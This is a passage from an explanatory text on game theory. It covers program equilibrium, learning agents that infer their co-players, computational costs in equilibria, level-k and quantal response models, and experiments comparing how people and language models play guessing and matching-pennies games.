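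She can't easily test this belief by experiment, either. If she decides to defect in round 100 to see what happens, an exact copy will decide the same and defect too. If she picks the round by tossing her own coin, Bob will probably get a different round from his coin and cooperate in hers, even though he is a copy, so the coin removes the dependence she wanted to measure. A better test would give the two programs many different decisions to make without randomizing, and check whether one program's choices help predict the other's after allowing for how often each picks each action.

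The problem is worse when players are also unsure about the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic strategies, in any environment, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, players might hold the dogmatic belief that any departure from their strategies would end all rewards. This happens because requiring beliefs to match experience rules out little. Evidential reasoning isn't the cause, since the same result holds for subjective Nash equilibrium.

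Embedded equilibrium is more restrictive only because the analyst supplies $q$. For two copies of one program, the facts about how they were made support a particular $q$. There may be no such facts for programs from two different companies, and the analyst could then get either cooperation or defection by choosing $q$ to produce it.

### Programs that read each other

Players can also make their actions depend on each other through ordinary causation. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to a computer, which runs them all. Each program can read the text of the others before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect", both cooperate.

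The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which each player chooses a program. Tennenholtz calls it a *program equilibrium*.

The players choose their programs independently, as Nash's definition requires. Only the resulting actions are correlated, because each program reads the other. Cooperating here is consistent with causal decision theory, since changing Alice's program would cause Bob's program to defect.

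The larger game has many other equilibria. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing programs. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could get from independent mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1. So in one program equilibrium, Bob always cooperates and Alice defects half the time, and on average she earns 2.5 and he earns 1.

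Comparing texts is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead describes programs that rely on mathematical proof, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind can cooperate even if their texts differ.

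Another approach is for each program to simulate the other. Two programs that always did this would never finish, but a small chance of stopping solves the problem. Suppose a program cooperates with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs will always cooperate, after a chain of 20 runs on average. Against one of them, a program that always defects earns $1 + 2 \times 0.05 = 1.1$, which is less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends this method to a much wider range of outcomes. It also proves that simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of randomness.

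All these methods assume that the program a player reads is the one that will run. Copies of one program need to know, or come to believe, that they are copies, but they don't need to read each other.

### Learners that infer who they are playing

Recent experiments use learners that can't read each other's code and must work out from behaviour what kind of player they face. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that infer other players' preferences instead of following a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat.

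In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly drawn fixed players, whose choices depended only on the previous round. The networks received no label identifying which kind of player they faced.

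They tried two training methods. The first was A2C, the standard algorithm from the friend-or-foe experiment. The second was inspired by embedded Bayesian agents and uses a network that predicts the learner's own actions and observations. The learner multiplies each action's predicted probability by an exponential of that action's estimated value, then retrains the network on the resulting games. This weighting has the same form as the best response in Ortega and Legg's model, with the learner's prediction of its own actions as the default strategy.

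Learners trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. They defected if they trained only against another learner, or if they were told at the start of each game who they were playing.

Weis and colleagues explain the result by training agents in stages. Agents trained against only the fixed players learned to identify an opponent within a game and adapt to it. A new agent trained against one of these learned to exploit its adaptation by pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two such exploiters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced this.

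None of these steps requires a learner to treat its current choice as evidence about the other's. A2C also led to cooperation, even though it doesn't predict its own actions. Learners that were told they were facing another learner defected, although knowing this should have made it easier to reason that similar agents choose alike. The learners could also influence each other over 100 rounds, which twins who meet only once can't do. The experiments show that learners can reach cooperation by inferring and influencing each other's behaviour, but they don't test whether the dependence between simultaneous choices can produce cooperation.

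## Adjusting the prediction for players who reason only so far

Predicting a Nash equilibrium means assuming that both players can work out their best responses and carry them out without effort. Real players lose count, get tired and stop thinking. This changes what Alice and Bob will do and how best to respond to them, since the best response to a player who stops reasoning early can be far from the equilibrium strategy.

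### When randomising costs too much

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game. You see a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns \$2, a wrong answer loses \$1,000, and declining earns \$1. If computation is free, it is always best to work out the answer. But once the number is so long that the computation costs more than the extra dollar, it is better to decline.

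In their model, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the result of the game and on how much computation the program uses. Counting computation in the payoff can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1 and a tie scores 0. Suppose running a program that always plays the same move lowers the player's payoff by 1, and running a program that randomises lowers it by 2.

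If Alice and Bob both choose evenly among the three moves, each gets $0 - 2 = -2$ on average. If Alice always played rock, she would still break even against Bob's mix, but the deduction for her program would fall from 2 to 1, so she would get −1. Whatever Bob does, some fixed move does at least as well as any mix and has a smaller deduction, so neither player randomises in equilibrium.

Fixed moves don't form an equilibrium either. If both play rock, each gets −1, and Alice could get $1 - 1 = 0$ by switching to paper. Bob would then get −2 and could get 0 by switching to scissors, and so on around the cycle.

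The argument works for any extra penalty $c$ for randomising, however small. But the even mix is still an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, with epsilon equal to $c$. The KL penalties in Ortega and Legg's model avoid the problem because, with even defaults, they penalise a player for favouring one move, not for randomising.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomising carries no penalty but exact randomising takes too long. Suppose players can toss coins, and computation lowers their payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses at most $T$ coins can produce only probabilities that are multiples of $1/2^T$, so it cannot play each of rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly one third. A player can get exact thirds by tossing two coins, playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and starting again on two tails, but this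 could take any number of tosses. Stopping after 10,000 tosses and playing rock if they all come up tails is good enough for any practical purpose, since the chance of this is about 1 in $10^{3010}$.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist under these conditions:

- each player chooses from a finite set of deterministic programs and can randomise among them at no extra cost;
- the players' private information can take only finitely many values;
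- a program can compute the payoffs and probabilities to any precision.

The programs themselves can still have different costs. The proof treats each program as a pure strategy whose payoff already includes its cost. This gives an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. The equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so the proof uses a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski to show that some equilibrium has probabilities a program can compute. In rock-paper-scissors with free randomising, both players mix evenly and each get an expected payoff of −1.

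Penalties for computation can also create equilibria. In Halpern and Pass's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. If both players know how many rounds there will be, the only ordinary equilibrium is to defect throughout. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires counting rounds. With 20 rounds and payoffs that lose a tenth of their value each round, that gain is worth $2 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.24$ at the start. If the penalty for the memory needed to count is at least that large, both players playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

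The model limits players in carrying out a strategy but not in choosing one. It still assumes that they know what resources every program uses and which program is best, and it doesn't count the effort of finding out.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

*Level-k* models limit how far players reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on.

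The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. Level-1 players then choose about 33, level-2 players about 22, and level-$k$ players about $50 \times (2/3)^k$. A level-10 player still chooses about 0.9. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because whoever chose the highest positive number would have a better chance of winning with a lower one.

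In a *cognitive hierarchy* model, each player believes the others are a mix of all the lower levels. For example, if a level-2 player thinks 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, she expects an average of 40 and chooses 27 instead of 22.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the experiment with groups of 15 to 18 people. Each group played four rounds and saw all the chosen numbers after each one. The winner of a round received 20 marks, about \$13. Four groups, 67 people in total, played with a multiplier of two thirds.

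In the first round their average choice was 36.7, so the winning number was about 25. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. Almost half the choices were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or above. A player who chose 0 would have lost to one who expected the others to think one step ahead.

Over the four rounds, the groups' median choices fell from between 28 and 35 to between 3 and 10. Nagel found no support for the idea that people had learned to reason more deeply. In every round, the most common choice stayed about two steps below the previous round's average. People moved towards the equilibrium because that average, which was their starting point, kept falling. Play close to an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that the players could have worked it out, and the same people may be far from equilibrium again in a new game.

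### Matching pennies with one payoff raised

At equilibrium, raising one of Alice's payoffs in matching pennies changes Bob's mix but not hers. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) tested this with people who played each game only once. Described as matching pennies, the first game gives Alice 80 cents if the sides match and 40 if they don't, and gives Bob 40 cents if they match and 80 if they don't. The experiment then changed only what Alice receives when both show heads.

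| Alice's payoff for two heads | Alice shows heads: equilibrium | Alice: observed | Bob shows heads: equilibrium | Bob: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

With equal payoffs the equilibrium predicts both sides well. With unequal ones it is badly wrong about Alice and roughly right about Bob.

In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often, but not always. This explains the direction of the error, because under this model a larger prize for heads makes Alice show heads more often. Bob expects this and shows tails more often, which partly offsets the attraction of the prize.

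If both players have the same inverse temperature, the logit version of the model doesn't explain the size of the error. Whatever that temperature is, it predicts that Alice shows heads at most about 85 per cent of the time in the 320-cent game. The model would match the data exactly only if Alice were about six times as sensitive to payoffs as Bob.

Level-k reasoning fits these one-shot games better. A level-1 Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to show either side, so she expects 180 cents from heads and 60 from tails, and she shows heads. A level-2 Bob foresees this and shows tails. Alice would switch to tails only at level 3, and few people seem to reason that far.

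The effect is smaller with practice. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reanalysed experiments by the economist Jack Ochs, in which one player's payoff for one outcome was 1, 4 or 9. Sixteen people played each game for 56 to 64 rounds with changing partners. The higher that payoff was, the more often people in that player's role chose the action that could earn it. This contradicts the Nash prediction, but this time the logit model predicted too large an effect.

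Goeree and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. They assume a sum of money $x$ is worth $x^{1-r}$ to a player. With $r = 0.43$, close to their estimates, a prize nine times as large is worth only about 3.5 times as much.

They tested this idea with a new game, in which each player chose between a safe action that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. If players don't mind risk, the second player takes the risky action at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium. Second players actually took it only 35 per cent of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six groups. The data rule out quantal response on its own, but they fit a version with risk aversion.

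### People and language models in the same games

How deeply a player should reason depends on how deeply the others do, so people may play differently against a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this with 72 students in April 2024 (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 2025). Each student played a three-player version of the two-thirds game against two other students, and later against ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2), for a prize of £3.

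The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 per cent against people to 15.3 per cent against the models. Of the eleven who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, and four said the models would cooperate to share the prize.

Both models chose 50, the level-0 choice, so any lower number would have won. But a student didn't need much faith in the models' reasoning to choose 0. Expecting the two models to choose the same number was a good reason to choose 0, because it beats or ties with any two opponents whose numbers match.

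The order of the tasks may also explain part of the result, because every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. Without the one session that began with this game, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant.

Newer models reason much further when told how deeply to reason. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, and the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B at depths from 1 to 10.

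Familiar games are poor tests of how far a model reasons, partly because they probably appeared in its training data. Zhang and Sarkar cite experiments in which models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in payoffs had moved the equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis that a model picks its reasoning level from the type of game it recognises rather than computing it from the payoffs.

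In familiar games, players at different levels can also make the same move. In matching pennies, suppose a level-0 Bob shows heads. A level-1 Alice matches him with heads, a level-2 Bob shows tails, a level-3 Alice shows tails, and a level-4 Bob shows heads again, so nobody can tell him from a level-0 Bob by his move.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each level leads to a different action. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, five players sit in a ring, and the right answers run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model that subtracts 3 each time errs at the fourth step.

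In one condition, each of the four models read a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned. All four stayed accurate at great depth, and their actions agreed with their written reasoning. Their mistakes usually came from taking the wrong number of steps rather than from miscalculating a best response.

In the other condition, the model was given only 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the opponent's level from them. Accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that varied between games. The task was sometimes very hard because the opponents made random errors. In the 50-to-70 game, for example, a level-1 opponent makes its best move about 96 per cent of the time at the most precise setting but only about 10 per cent of the time at the noisiest.

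This second condition is closer to ordinary play, where opponents don't say how they reason. The experiment measures whether a model can reason to a given depth, so it doesn't show how deeply the model will reason when nobody specifies an opponent.

### Playing safe or exploiting the other side

If Bob is predictable, Alice can do better than her equilibrium strategy, but she gives up its guarantee. For example, if he shows heads 60 per cent of the time in ordinary matching pennies, always showing heads earns her a fifth of a penny per round on average, while a fair coin only breaks even. But if Bob notices and switches to always showing tails, she loses a penny per round. Always showing heads is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he has switched is below one in six.

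She can limit the possible loss by leaning only slightly towards heads. If she shows heads 60 per cent of the time, she wins 0.04 per round against the biased Bob and can lose at most 0.2. But the ratio of gain to loss is the same as before, so the one-in-six threshold doesn't change.

Bob may also be biased on purpose. While Alice tosses a fair coin, showing heads too often costs him nothing, because every strategy breaks even against hers. He can do this for 100 rounds as bait, wait until she always shows heads, and then take a penny every round until she notices. A long record of biased play is therefore much weaker evidence about an opponent who can adapt than about one who can't.

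In matching pennies, Alice can't both guarantee that she breaks even and profit from Bob's bias, because only flipping a fair coin gives that guarantee. Other games let her do some of both. Suppose Bob could also stand his penny on its edge, which always loses. Alice would then win a penny whenever he did so, even if she only flipped a fair coin. She could risk that penny on a guess about his next move and still be sure of at least breaking even on average.

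The guarantee belongs to zero-sum games. In the game where a bystander gives Alice two extra pennies for two heads, her equilibrium strategy of showing heads half the time earns her a third of a penny per round if Bob plays his part, but nothing if he always shows tails. Showing heads only a third of the time earns her exactly a third of a penny whatever Bob does:

$$\tfrac13(4q-1) + \tfrac23(1-2q) = \tfrac13.$$

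This is the safer choice if Alice doubts that Bob will play the equilibrium and can't predict how he will depart from it. Choosing 0 in the first round of the two-thirds game gives no such protection either, since it usually loses.

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, studied who exploits whom when people play repeatedly. They designed a game in which both players earn the same at equilibrium. To play the equilibrium, Player 1 has to choose the action with the largest possible reward most often, while Player 2 has to resist the action with the largest possible reward and choose it least often.

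In the first experiment, 64 people played two blocks of 100 rounds, each against a different person. Players 2 chose the tempting action 48 per cent of the time in the first block and 45 per cent in the second, more often than in equilibrium. Only 15 per cent earned more than their opponent. Those who played closer to equilibrium lost to their opponents by smaller margins, but they didn't earn significantly more in total.

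In the second experiment, 76 people played against two learning programs. One used fictitious play, and the other also took into account how its own moves would change the person's behaviour. People in Player 1's role won more against the simpler program. People in Player 2's role did equally well against both.

The same weakness can therefore reduce a player's payoff a lot in one role and only a little in another. Before trying to exploit an opponent, an analyst should check which side the payoffs lead into mistakes. If it is the analyst's own side, moving closer to equilibrium may help more than trying to outguess the opponent.

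Exploiting someone's limited depth of reasoning also requires estimating that depth correctly. In the two-thirds game, an error of one level shifts the best choice by only a few numbers, but in matching pennies, an error of two levels turns a certain win into a certain loss, because a level-2 Bob shows tails and a level-4 Bob shows heads. Choosing a best response to an estimated level therefore makes more sense against a crowd that plays once, or a program that can't change, than against a single opponent who is also estimating Alice's level.

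### Can these models predict a new game?

All these models have parameters that an analyst can adjust after seeing the data, so a good fit may mean little. Halpern and Pass raise this objection to their own model, in which an analyst can make any strategies that programs can carry out an equilibrium by assuming a large enough penalty for using every other strategy. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know aren't the best, because switching takes effort.

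The reply makes it plausible that reasoning takes effort, but it doesn't limit what an analyst may assume about that effort. The proposed experiment is more useful. If people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because counting rounds takes effort, showing them the number of rounds left should change how they play. If it doesn't, this explanation is probably wrong.

An analyst using a level-k model can choose what level-0 players do and how many people are at each level. Nagel tested these assumptions by changing the multiplier. Starting from 50, level-1 and level-2 players should choose 25 and 12.5 when the multiplier is a half, and 67 and 89 when it is four thirds. In both cases, as with two thirds, players' choices clustered around the predicted steps more than chance would explain. A starting point of 100, where the textbook argument for the equilibrium begins, didn't fit all three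 versions.

This shows that the same starting point works across close variants of one game. The evidence is weaker for games of different kinds. Griessinger and colleagues also gave their first group of players a set of one-shot games, and found that people who learned in a sophisticated way in the repeated game didn't reliably reason well in the one-shot games. An analyst therefore can't measure a player's level in one game and assume it applies in all others.

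For quantal response, Haile and colleagues proved that a free choice of error distribution can fit anything, so the useful evidence comes from holding parameters fixed across games. Goeree and colleagues estimated risk aversion and noise separately for three sets of matching-pennies experiments:

| Experiments | Risk aversion $r$ | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| The safe and risky game | 0.44 | 0.150 |
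| Four games from a study published in 2000 | 0.43 | 0.042 |

Risk aversion hardly changes between games, so an estimate from one should be useful in another. The noise varies by a factor of 15, even though the payoffs are on a common scale from 0 to 1.

Goeree and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the players of the safe and risky game separately chose between lotteries, with no opponent. The lottery choices alone gave a risk aversion of 0.31 and an estimate of the noise. With these values, the model predicted a point very close to the average behaviour in the game.

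Quantal response equilibrium may also predict the wrong direction for an effect when players learn from rewards. Griessinger and colleagues found in simulations that raising the largest payoffs moved learning programs further from equilibrium. They report that quantal response equilibrium predicts the opposite.

An analyst facing a new game can thus reuse an estimate of risk aversion from other games with some confidence, and can expect most people to reason one or two steps ahead when they first play. Estimates of the noise are much harder to reuse. If Alice is indifferent to risk, changing the noise alone can move the logit prediction for her in the 320-cent game anywhere between 50 and 85 per cent heads, so a prediction made in advance should come with a range.
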